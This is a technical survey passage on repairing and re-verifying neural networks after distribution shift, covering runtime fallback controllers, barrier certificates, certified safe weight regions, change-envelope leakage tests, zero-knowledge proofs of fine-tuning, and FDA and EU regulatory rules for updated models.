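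A guarantee over a region is easier to obtain when the region is small and well defined. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses interval bounds to make a network give consistent answers to people who should be treated alike, such as applicants who differ only in sex. In the best result across four datasets, 93% of the whole input space met this requirement after repair.

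On present evidence, guarantees generally cover less as networks get larger.

| Method | Size of network | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Stricman | Up to a few hundred parameters | Every input in a region |
| Dong and colleagues, aircraft networks | About 13,000 parameters | Every input in a region, if the repair succeeds |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur, digits | 88,010 parameters | Every input on the listed lines |
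| Sotoudeh and Thakur, photographs | 727,626 parameters | The listed images |
| Hsu and colleagues | 66 million parameters or more | The listed texts |

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, also conclude that formal methods often perform poorly on larger networks. Their method instead estimates which neurons contribute most to a fault and searches for better weights for only those neurons. It typically lowers accuracy by less than 2% but gives no guarantee.

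### Speed, and the next shift

All of these repairs take much longer than the 33 milliseconds between camera frames. Sotoudeh and Thakur's fastest repair, which changed the last layer of the digit classifier to correct ten lines, took 1.7 seconds. Correcting 100 photographs in SqueezeNet took 99 seconds, so a single photograph might take about a second if the time scales with the number of images. The repairs used up to 32 processor cores and 300 gigabytes of memory, which a car is unlikely to have to spare. The method also requires knowing which layer to repair and what the right output is. It could therefore meet only the looser deadlines, such as the time between releases.

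A minimal repair is also fragile when the inputs keep changing, because it usually brings the output exactly to the limit. In the two-parameter example, the repaired network gives $f(2)=1$, so an input of 2.1 already violates the requirement. In Wei and Liu's terms, the repair leaves zero margin for movement. Engineers can add a margin by setting a stricter limit. Requiring $f(2)\le0.8$ sets $w$ to 0.4, and the original limit then holds up to an input of 2.5. But $f(4)$ falls further, from 2 to 1.6. A repair that lasts longer under drift therefore tends to change the network's other behaviour more.

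The experiment on foggy digits shows that a repair may generalize poorly even without a new shift in the inputs. After the repair of its last layer, the network classified every image along the 100 lines correctly, but only 65.5% of other foggy digits. The repair and the test used the same kind of fog, so this figure doesn't measure how accurate the network would be under a different shift, such as from fog to snow.

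A guarantee over a region is more durable when the region is defined by physical quantities. If a repaired aircraft network is proved never to advise a turn towards an intruder within a certain distance, the guarantee holds regardless of how often such encounters occur or at what angles. A distribution shift within that region can't invalidate the proof, though a later change to the weights can.

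## Can verification results drive repair while the system runs?

Wei and Liu's algorithm stops when it returns "Need repair", and the repair methods above work on networks that are out of use. To repair a system that keeps running, engineers have to build a loop around it:

1. Monitor the network, or verify its next outputs.
2. Find a violation, or an action that would lead to one.
3. Hand control to something safe.
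4. Repair the network.
5. Verify the repaired network.
6. Hand control back.

Researchers have built parts of this loop almost only for networks that act as controllers. A controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle. Its safety requirement usually concerns the states the machine reaches, so the action that causes a violation may come many steps before it. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle blocks the road 24 metres ahead, the car will hit it two seconds later even under full braking. The handover must therefore happen while a safe action still exists.

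### Handing over and handing back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, build on Simplex, an older design that pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a fallback controller, a simpler one with a safety proof. The proof holds only if the fallback takes over in time. Let $\mathcal U$ be the set of unsafe states, $\beta(s)$ the fallback's action in state $s$, and $f(s,a)$ the state that follows action $a$. The recoverable region is the largest set $\mathcal R$ for which

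$$s\in\mathcal R\ \Rightarrow\ f(s,\beta(s))\in\mathcal R,\qquad \mathcal R\cap\mathcal U=\emptyset .$$

If the fallback takes over while the machine is inside $\mathcal R$, the machine never leaves $\mathcal R$. A decision module checks each action that the neural controller proposes, for example by simulating it for one time step. If the action would take the machine out of $\mathcal R$, the module discards the action and gives control to the fallback.

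One test system is a simulated rover whose fallback begins by braking to a stop, which takes 0.2 metres at the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s. With a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors, the rover is recoverable at top speed if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The neural controller regains control only when that distance reaches 0.81 metres. The extra 0.4 metres, which the rover covers in five time steps at top speed, prevents control from switching back and forth.

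In the original Simplex design, once the fallback took over, it kept control permanently. Returning control to an unchanged network would risk the same mistake, so Phan and colleagues retrain the network while the fallback is in charge. They don't verify the retrained network, because the decision module still checks each of its actions and keeps the rover safe even if retraining makes the network worse. This safety argument requires an accurate model of the next step, full knowledge of the rover's state, and a valid proof for the fallback.

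*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses a safety controller that looks several steps ahead, which allows gentler corrections than a fixed fallback such as emergency braking. The controller searches for a sequence of actions that starts with the network's proposed action and meets the requirement throughout. If it finds none, it searches again without requiring that action and substitutes the first action of the new sequence. In a driving simulator, the search took 0.39 seconds on average, while the car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. This is too slow for a real car, which can't pause for the result as a simulator can. The search also used a simplified model of the car, so the corrections weren't proven to meet the requirement.

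### Learning from near misses

While the fallback controls the machine, Phan and colleagues run the neural controller in shadow mode. At each time step they simulate the action it would have taken, give that action a reward, and update the weights. For the rover, the reward is −20,000 for an unrecoverable action and 10,000 for reaching the target. Any other action gets a small penalty that grows with the distance to the target.

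The training data excludes the fallback's own actions, because a network that imitated them would be as cautious as the fallback. The dangerous actions, however, are valuable examples. In a separate experiment on balancing a pendulum, networks trained on the dangerous actions, with a penalty, never proposed an unrecoverable action, while networks trained only on safe substitutes proposed one in all 1,000 test runs.

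The fallback took over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs. It was in control for about 71,000 time steps in total, or two hours of simulated time, and the network received the same number of updates. Phan and colleagues then tested successive versions of the network from the same 1,000 starting positions, without the fallback.

| Online updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
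|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Continuing the original training for 3 million more samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because online training concentrates on the states where the network fails. The experiment shows that online retraining can remove existing faults, but it provides little evidence about adapting to new conditions because the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout.

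The second case study was an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The researchers deliberately under-trained its network to produce a poor controller, as might result when a patient differs from the training model. The fallback can only switch off the pump, because insulin already delivered can't be removed. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained network in none. The paper reports only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers if each takeover triggers retraining.

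Zhou and colleagues do train on the safety controller's actions, and they analyse what this does to performance. Suppose a run has $H$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the original network was optimal apart from safety. If $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run, the interventions add at most

$$\epsilon_1H+\epsilon_2(H-1)+\epsilon_3\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

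to the expected cost. For $H=100$, the last term alone exceeds the highest possible cost of a whole run once $\epsilon_3$ passes about 2%. The bound is therefore informative only when repeated interventions are rare. It does explain why copying the safety controller perfectly could still produce a poor driver.

Their remedy is to keep the repaired network close to the original. They first train on the interventions until the safety controller no longer steps in. They then compute small changes to the resulting safe runs that bring the actions closer to the original network's without breaking the safety rule. They train on the adjusted runs and repeat the process.

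The driving simulator included a roundabout with a patch of frictionless ice. The car's target speed was 8 m/s, and if it left its lane, it had to return within five seconds. With the original network, the car skidded out of its lane and stayed out.

| Controller | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
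| Original network with safety controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Network trained on interventions | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Network repaired with minimal deviation | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

With the ice removed, the network trained only on interventions still steered inwards at that point and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. The network repaired with minimal deviation stayed in its lane, which would matter on a real road as soon as the ice melted.

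Zhou and colleagues treat a repair as successful once the safety controller makes no corrections in a batch of runs. The batch in the driving test was ten runs, which is weak evidence of safety, because a network that needed correction in one run in ten would still pass about 35% of the time.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate offers a proof in place of test runs. It is a function $B$ that gives every state of the machine a number, and it must satisfy three conditions. With $\pi$ for the controller, $S_0$ for the set of starting states, $S_u$ for the unsafe states and some constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, these are

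$$\begin{aligned}
B(x)&\le 0 &&\text{for all } x\in S_0,\\
B(x)&>0 &&\text{for all } x\in S_u,\\
B\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)&\le\lambda B(x) &&\text{for all } x\notin S_u.
\end{aligned}$$

The machine starts at a value of 0 or below. By the third condition, the next value is then also 0 or below, and so is every value after it. Unsafe states all have positive values, so the machine never reaches one.

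Suppose a machine's position $x$ halves at each step, it starts between 1 and 1.2, and positions of 2 or more are unsafe. The function $B(x)=x-1.5$ with $\lambda=0.5$ meets all three conditions. Now an obstacle appears between −0.5 and −0.3. The machine never goes there, but $B$ is negative on the obstacle, so the second condition fails and $B$ no longer proves the machine safe. Replacing $B$ with the larger of $x-1.5$ and $-x$ restores the proof without changing the controller. If the obstacle appears between 0.5 and 0.6 instead, the machine hits it on its first step, so no certificate can exist and the controller has to change.

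For complicated machines, researchers train a second network as the certificate. Training doesn't guarantee that the three conditions hold everywhere, but they are still useful for monitoring. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, check the conditions along the path of a machine whose equations of motion are unknown. They work in continuous time, with the signs reversed. One monitor warns when an observed state is unsafe or breaks a certificate condition. It uses two consecutive observations to estimate how fast $B$ is changing. Another monitor uses a limit on acceleration to estimate how soon a violation could occur, so it can warn in advance.

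After each warning, the program adds the flagged state to the training examples for the conditions that apply to it, then retrains the controller and the certificate together. The loss is the average amount by which each condition fails.

One test of verification-driven repair used a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original controller kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Retraining on states where the drone was already unsafe raised this to 96.61% with 878 new examples. Retraining on certificate violations raised it to 99.13% with 548. A certificate violation can occur while the drone is still safe, so it provides training examples from before the drone becomes unsafe.

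The repaired certificate still isn't a proof. A valid certificate must always satisfy the third condition, but this one satisfied it 45% of the time before repair and about 91% afterwards. A safety rate of 99.13% means about one second in an unsafe state during each two-minute flight. Yu and colleagues say their method gives no guarantee and recommend it for controllers that already have a safety rate of at least 90%.

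### Repairing the proof around a new obstacle

If the equations of motion are known, repair can restore the proof itself. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with a controller that has a valid certificate and an environment where a new obstacle has appeared. They draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere outside it. Inside the box, they search for a new certificate in three stages.

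1. Keep the controller and change only the last layer of the certificate network. The earlier layers turn a state into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and the certificate is $w\cdot\phi(x)$, so the three conditions are linear in the weights $w$. A linear program, as in Sotoudeh and Thakur's repairs, finds suitable weights or the smallest total violation.
2. If some violation remains, adjust the controller by gradient descent to reduce it, and solve the linear program again after each update.
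3. If the second stage runs out of time, retrain the controller and the certificate inside the box.

In the halving example, the obstacle between −0.5 and −0.3 requires only a new certificate, while the one between 0.5 and 0.6 also requires a new controller.

The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, but a linear program can handle only finitely many constraints. The method therefore checks a grid of states and adds a margin. If the left side of a condition can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every state lies within $\eta$ of a grid point, then a value of at most $-L\eta$ at each grid point guarantees a value of at most 0 at every state. The method suits only small state spaces because the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

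The new certificate must also fit the old one at the edge of the box. When the machine moves from a state $x$ outside the box to a state $x^+$ inside it, the third condition becomes

$$\alpha B_{\text{new}}(x^+)\le\lambda B(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive scaling factor. A similar inequality applies when the machine leaves. The last step of the method computes a set that contains every possible crossing and checks the worst case. If this succeeds, the machine provably avoids both the old and the new unsafe states.

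Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small control problems, and the repair succeeded every time. They also tried retraining the controller and certificate from scratch, with a two-hour limit. The table gives times for the first three obstacles.

| Problem | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second | Repair, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
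| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | Failed | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s |

Full retraining failed on the second and third obstacles in all four problems. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times is therefore based on only three successful retraining runs. Repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast as those runs. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned on average 16.2% less reward than the original controllers.

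The two slowest repairs took over five and over fifteen minutes because they needed the third stage, although the abstract reports "tens of seconds on average". Repairs for later obstacles were faster because each started from the previous repair's certificate. When Lv and colleagues started from the original certificate instead, the first two stages timed out on every later obstacle they report for Mountain Car and the pendulum.

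Repair time also depends on the size of the box. For the third obstacle on Mountain Car, finding a certificate took 12 seconds with the standard box and 95 seconds with a box scaled up by 20%. A box scaled up by 40% needed local retraining, which took 403 seconds, and with a box scaled down by 40% the repair failed. An operator who doesn't know the right size in advance can't be sure how long the machine will need protection.

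The main alternative to repair is shielding, which checks every action for as long as the system runs and overrides dangerous ones. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, shielding took 573 seconds of computation, against 96 seconds for the three repairs. If shielding's computation is spread evenly over the runs, repair takes less computation overall after about 33 runs on B1 and about 146 on B2. Repair therefore makes sense for a mining robot that passes the same rockfall every day, but not for avoiding a pedestrian who crosses the road once.

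The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are known and that a perception system has already found the obstacle and its extent. It also assumes that the machine can't pass from one repair box to another in a single step, which rules out obstacles that are very close together.

### Finding the action that caused the failure

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a failed verification to find which earlier action to change. Its method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and output one fixed action in each. The verifier begins with boxes that cover all the starting states and computes, step by step, boxes that contain every state the machine could reach. These boxes also cover the motion between time steps, which Lv and colleagues' conditions leave out.

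When a box reaches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action in the preceding cell that keeps every resulting box safe. If there is none, as for the car 24 metres from the obstacle, it goes back one more step and searches again. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs. The final patch changes the controller only in the cells that need correcting.

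Any repaired controller that ReachECO returns is provably safe for the number of steps verified, and in some cases for unlimited time. The search always ends, and it finds a repair whenever one exists among the actions it tries, provided the computed boxes are tight enough to prove the repair safe and the solver doesn't time out.

On an adaptive cruise control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers tested, with a proof that the repaired controllers never hit the car ahead. Verification and repair took 19 seconds on average, and the repair changed 12.6% of the cells. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the process took 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of the cells. Fine-tuning the same type of controller on the verifier's counterexamples, with the same set supplied, took 25 seconds and changed 96.9%.

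In another task, a car controller behaved safely in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Simulated runs almost never visited several of those cells, so the fault may have been real but rare. There may also have been no fault, because the boxes contain some states the machine can't reach. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which, but the repaired controller is provably safe either way.

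### Timing and protection

None of these five systems carries out the whole loop with a proof at each step.

| System | When the repair happens | Protection meanwhile | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Between inputs, over thousands of steps for the rover | Fallback controller | The machine stays safe, whatever the network proposes |
| Zhou and colleagues | After a batch of runs | Safety controller, too slow for real time in the driving test | A limit on the performance cost of interventions |
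| Yu and colleagues | After a batch of runs | None | Nothing about the repaired controller |
| Lv and colleagues | Within 11 seconds to 16 minutes of finding an obstacle | None included | The repaired system avoids old and new obstacles |
| Kresse and colleagues | After a failed verification, before use | None needed | The repaired controller is safe for the verified period |

Phan and colleagues have a fallback but no proof for the retrained network. Lv and colleagues have a proof for the repaired controller, but the machine has no fallback during the repair. Combining the two approaches looks feasible for some machines. The fallback would have to be safe around the new obstacle. The rover's fallback is safe there because it brakes for whatever its sensors detect, but a fallback proved safe only for a fixed map might drive into the obstacle. The fallback would also have to keep the machine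 safe for as long as the repair takes. A parked rover can wait sixteen minutes, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and a diabetic patient can't go without insulin indefinitely.

### Why image classifiers have no equivalent

The rover can brake safely in any recoverable state, but an image classifier has no label that is safe for every image. If it output "pedestrian" whenever it was uncertain, the car would brake for shadows and risk being hit from behind. It could output "don't know", but then another part of the car would have to act, and any safety proof would apply to that part. A simpler classifier could take over, but it would have no proof that its labels are correct, and it might also misclassify an over-exposed frame.

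Classifiers also lack a full specification. A simple inequality on distance can define the rover's unsafe states, in which an obstacle is too close, but nobody can write an inequality that picks out every image containing a pedestrian. A verifier can therefore check only whether a label is stable, not whether it is correct, so its results don't show what label a repair should produce. A barrier certificate can't be used either, because it requires an equation that links each state and action to the next state, and no such equation predicts the next camera frame from the current frame and its label.

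The loops for controllers don't avoid this problem, because they rely on correct perception. Lv and colleagues' repair begins only after a perception system reports the new obstacle. If a network in that system misses the obstacle, no repair starts, and the old certificate remains valid for a map that is now wrong.

Wei and Liu's human-motion predictor is a more promising candidate, because its requirement is a set of physical limits on speed and acceleration. A fallback could predict that a person will continue at their current velocity, capped at the maximum speed, and it would always meet the requirement. The prediction could still be badly wrong, because the limits exclude only impossible movements, and a person can step off the kerb without warning while staying well within them.

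## What must be shown before a changed network is put to use?

An update that fixes one fault can break something that worked before, as WARP's repairs did on ordinary texts. The most cautious response is to repeat every test the original network passed, but the conditions that prompted the update may change before the tests are finished. Reusing old proofs speeds up re-verification, though each new set of weights still needs its own check. Several recent methods instead set limits before the update is made, so the operator only has to check that the update stays within them.

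### Safe parameter regions

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, certify a whole set of weights at once. Let $\phi(\theta,x,y)$ be a penalty, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and let $P$ be the distribution of the old data. A connected set $T$ that contains the current weights is a safe parameter region if

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta\quad\text{for all }\theta'\in T.$$

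With $\delta=0.1$, every network whose weights lie in the region $T$ is at least 90% accurate on the old data. This guarantee holds for any training method and any training data, even data an attacker has chosen, as long as the final weights lie in $T$.

A region that contains only the current weights meets this definition but allows no update, so the aim is to find the largest such region. Finding it exactly is intractable, so the method searches among simple shapes. The simplest is a box, which gives each weight its own range, as in Wei and Liu's interval networks.

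1. For each old example, carry the ranges through the network with interval arithmetic. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.
2. Combine the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still wins, every network in the box classifies this example correctly.
3. Average the worst-case penalties over all the examples.
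4. Widen the ranges by gradient steps, with a penalty that grows whenever the average exceeds $\delta$.
5. Certify the finished box with a separate calculation, because the search may end slightly outside the limit.

Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The search therefore uses the probability of the correct class, and only the final certificate uses true accuracy.

During an update, the training program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end:

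$$\theta_i\leftarrow\min\big(\max(\hat\theta_i,\theta_i^L),\,\theta_i^U\big).$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the proposed weight, and $\theta_i^L$ and $\theta_i^U$ are the ends of its range. This step is called projection. If the network must preserve several old tasks, the program projects onto the overlap of their boxes.

### Results on digits, photographs and text

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network learned five pairs of digits one after another. When the network was given the pair each image came from, it retained the earlier pairs under every method tested. In the harder versions, it had to separate odd from even digits, or identify every digit seen so far, without that information, and its accuracy fell as the pairs accumulated. The region method did about as well as methods without guarantees, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and also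 certified a minimum accuracy.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the 18-layer image classifier ResNet-18 on the first pair of classes and then updated only its final classifier. The region method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives at separating animals from vehicles, but its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the alternatives actually reached. Identifying all ten classes remained very difficult for every method.

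The language tests used frozen features from five commercial or open models. A linear classifier learned to detect hate speech in one dataset and then adapted to five others. Staying inside the region sometimes lowered accuracy on the new data slightly, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues could certify that any permitted update would preserve much of the original accuracy. Tests of sentiment classification on posts in eight languages gave similar results. In all these tests, the guarantee covers a single layer on top of a language model, not updates to the model itself.

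Interval bounds become looser with depth, and ranges in the early layers widen the final bounds most. In a deep network, the method may therefore let the early layers hardly change. This seriously limits the method if the new inputs require new low-level features, for example to recognise shapes in fog.

Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to find the region, while ordinary training took 16 seconds. The region can be found before the inputs change, and projection during the update takes little computation.

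### What the region can exclude

A region of weights that preserves old behaviour may not contain the weights needed for the new inputs. The earlier two-parameter network, $f(x)=w\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+b$, has $w=1$ and $b=0$. If $f(2)$ must stay between 1.5 and 2.5, the largest box centred on these weights has $w$ ranging from 0.875 to 1.125 and $b$ from −0.25 to 0.25.

Suppose new inputs require $f(4)=6$. The weights $w=2$ and $b=-2$ meet both requirements, because they leave $f(2)$ at 2. But they lie outside the box, and $f(4)$ is at most 4.75 for every network inside it. The box must include every combination of values in its ranges, so it can't require $b$ to fall by 2 whenever $w$ rises by 1.

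A zonotope, which is like a box with slanted sides, can express such a rule. In this example, the zonotope

$$(w,b)=(1,0)+s\,(1,-2)+t\,(0,0.5),\qquad -1\le s,t\le1,$$

contains the required weights and keeps $f(2)=2+0.5t$ within its limits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' framework allows zonotopes, but they work out and test the method only for boxes.

Experiments with this method show that confining a network's weights to a box, an allowed range for each weight, can exclude good solutions. In the version of the MNIST test that required identifying every digit, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. Always answering with one of those two digits would have scored about 50%. The search for the box had mostly widened the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output and kept the important weights nearly fixed. Boxes saved early in the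 search often worked better than the larger ones found later.

With a small sample of the future data, the search could identify the weights the next task would need and freeze the other 82.5%. Accuracy on the new pair rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. The best result without future data was 39%. The method therefore works best when engineers know roughly what change to expect, but often they do not.

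Protecting a narrow rule may leave the network more room to change than protecting overall accuracy. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies boxes to reinforcement learning in small grid worlds, where a program can list every dangerous action. To guarantee that the network's most probable action is safe in a state with $k$ safe actions, it is enough to prove that the safe actions' combined probability exceeds $k/(k+1)$. At least one safe action then has a probability above $1/(k+1)$, while all the unsafe actions together have less than that.

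In one game, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes and was then retrained on a map with the holes elsewhere. The agent learned the new map perfectly with every method. On the original map, 10% of runs were safe after unrestricted retraining, 60% after EWC and 100% after the box method. The network's input identified the map, which made it easier to keep both behaviours.

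A second game had no such clue. The box method still preserved the rule against collecting poisoned apples, but the agent's score on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after unrestricted retraining. The guarantee also doesn't cover the new task's dangers. Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that the region may not contain a policy that reaches the goal on either task.

### Relying on samples of the old data

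In the grid worlds, the program can check every dangerous state. For images or text it has only a sample from $P$, so a region may look safe by luck. With $N$ independent examples and a penalty between 0 and 1, the average worst-case penalty on the sample must satisfy

$$\hat\phi_N\le\delta-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. For $\beta=5\%$, the required margin is 12.2 percentage points with 100 examples and 3.9 points with 1,000. This calculation treats the region as fixed before the examples were drawn, so engineers should certify it on examples that they didn't use to shape it.

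The certificate also applies only to the old distribution. A region built from daylight images preserves accuracy in daylight, but the network could still fail at dusk. After a concept shift, the region may preserve answers that are now wrong.

### Declared change envelopes

Usama and Qadir, whose test for comparing two models came up earlier, limit which inputs an update may affect. Before training, the developer declares a set of inputs $E$, called a change envelope, such as all medical questions. The developer also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its definition, so that nobody can redraw it afterwards. The operator then runs both models on the same unlabelled inputs and estimates the leakage, which is the share of decisions outside $E$ that changed:

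$$\lambda=P\big(\text{decisions differ}\mid x\notin E\big).$$

A limit on all changed decisions would be less useful, because it would also count intended changes. One update taught a model to file science news under business. News made up 8.9% of the inputs, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions on news, so it would have changed 2.1% of all decisions even with no leakage to other inputs.

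The test is a bet against the hypothesis that leakage is at least some limit $\varepsilon$. For a guess $q$ of the leakage, with $q$ below $\varepsilon$, each unchanged decision multiplies the capital by $(1-q)/(1-\varepsilon)$ and each changed one by $q/\varepsilon$. The full test splits its capital among several guesses and certifies the update when the total reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest allowed chance of a wrong certificate. With $\varepsilon=2\%$ and $\alpha=5\%$, 172 unchanged decisions in a row are enough. The inputs must be independent, which consecutive video frames are not.

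Ordinary fine-tuning did not pass even when the limit on changed decisions outside an update's envelope was 5%. Medical, legal and news-filing updates to two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, changed between 9.5% and 30.5% of those decisions. Accuracy tests can miss such changes. One medical update raised accuracy outside its envelope by 1.1 points while changing 9.9% of the decisions there.

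The most effective remedy was anchoring, which penalises the new model when its answers to unlabelled questions differ from the old model's. It reduced leakage from 9.9% to 1.4% for that medical update and from 21.8% to 1.1% for the news update on the same model. The news update kept its full intended effect, but the medical update lost part of its small gain. The anchoring questions had to have the same format as the questions in use.

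Leakage can be low on average even when an update does concentrated damage to some groups of inputs. One update meant to change specific facts had only 5.3% leakage but changed about 90% of decisions on questions about related entities. Usama and Qadir recommend certifying important groups of inputs separately. They also warn that the certificate doesn't show whether the changes inside the envelope are improvements. The method fails for open-ended chat, because running the unchanged model with a different batch size altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its responses.

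Leakage can also accumulate over repeated updates. The bounds for individual updates add up, so with a bound of 5% each, the total reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. Twenty updates would take about four days at the five-hour cycle that Cursor uses for Composer.

A further shift in the inputs weakens the certificate too. If no kind of input outside the envelope becomes more than twice as common, the share of all inputs with unintended changes can at most double. This limit does not apply if an entirely new kind of input appears.

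### Proofs of limited weight change

A regulator sometimes needs to check an update to a network whose weights the company keeps secret. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their proofs cover the overall size of the change, the number of changed weights, and the rank of the change, which LoRA keeps low.

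To prove that only a few weights changed, the company commits to a hidden list $\Delta'$ of its changes. The verifier draws a random vector $r$ and checks that

$$r\cdot(W^*-W_0)=r\cdot\Delta',$$

where $W_0$ and $W^*$ are the old and new weights. The calculation uses whole numbers modulo a prime $q$ of about 256 bits. If the company changed any weight that isn't on the list, the two sides agree by chance with probability only $1/q$.

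For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, a combined proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. These times are provisional because the prototype simulated part of the cryptography. The check on an update's overall size looks weaker than claimed. With the stated settings, its threshold is about 4.4 times the allowed size, so it should reject an update 1.5 times too large only about 13% of the time, whereas Shang and colleagues report 99.6%.

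Even a perfect proof of this kind limits only the weights. If a classifier adds a constant to its score for each class, lowering the constant for "pedestrian" far enough stops it from ever reporting a pedestrian, although only one number has changed. Low rank doesn't ensure similar behaviour either. Usama and Qadir's LoRA updates had rank 16, so they would pass a check that limits rank to 16, yet one of them changed 30.5% of decisions outside its envelope.

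If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of weight change, then limiting the overall size of the weight change to $\epsilon$ limits the change in output to $L\epsilon$. For a deep network, $L$ can be so large that this bound allows almost any answer. Shang and colleagues therefore recommend combining their proofs with tests of behaviour.

### What regulators require

Regulators have started to accept some updates that a manufacturer plans in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. According to *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione), the plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the company will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025)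 explains that changes covered by the plan then need no new marketing application, while some other modifications still do.

The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024) and issued a later version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. The agency states that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities" (quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens).

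Such a plan suits a scan classifier that engineers retrain every few months on labelled images and release only if it passes tests fixed in advance. Test-time adaptation is harder to cover, because the plan would have to explain how the manufacturer validates weights that change after every unlabelled batch. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that safe parameter regions could provide evidence for planned updates. A manufacturer could certify a region before approval and later show that each update stayed inside it.

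The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. These systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale and another after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. An unforeseen change requires a new assessment if it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider would therefore find it hard to use this exemption when a system adapts to a shift in its inputs that nobody predicted.

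Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, as can happen in recommendation systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

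The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers networks that engineers train offline and freeze before approval, but not networks that keep learning in operation. Under that guidance, an aircraft manufacturer could retrain a network on the ground and seek approval for the new version, but it would have no agreed way to get approval for a network that changes its weights in flight.
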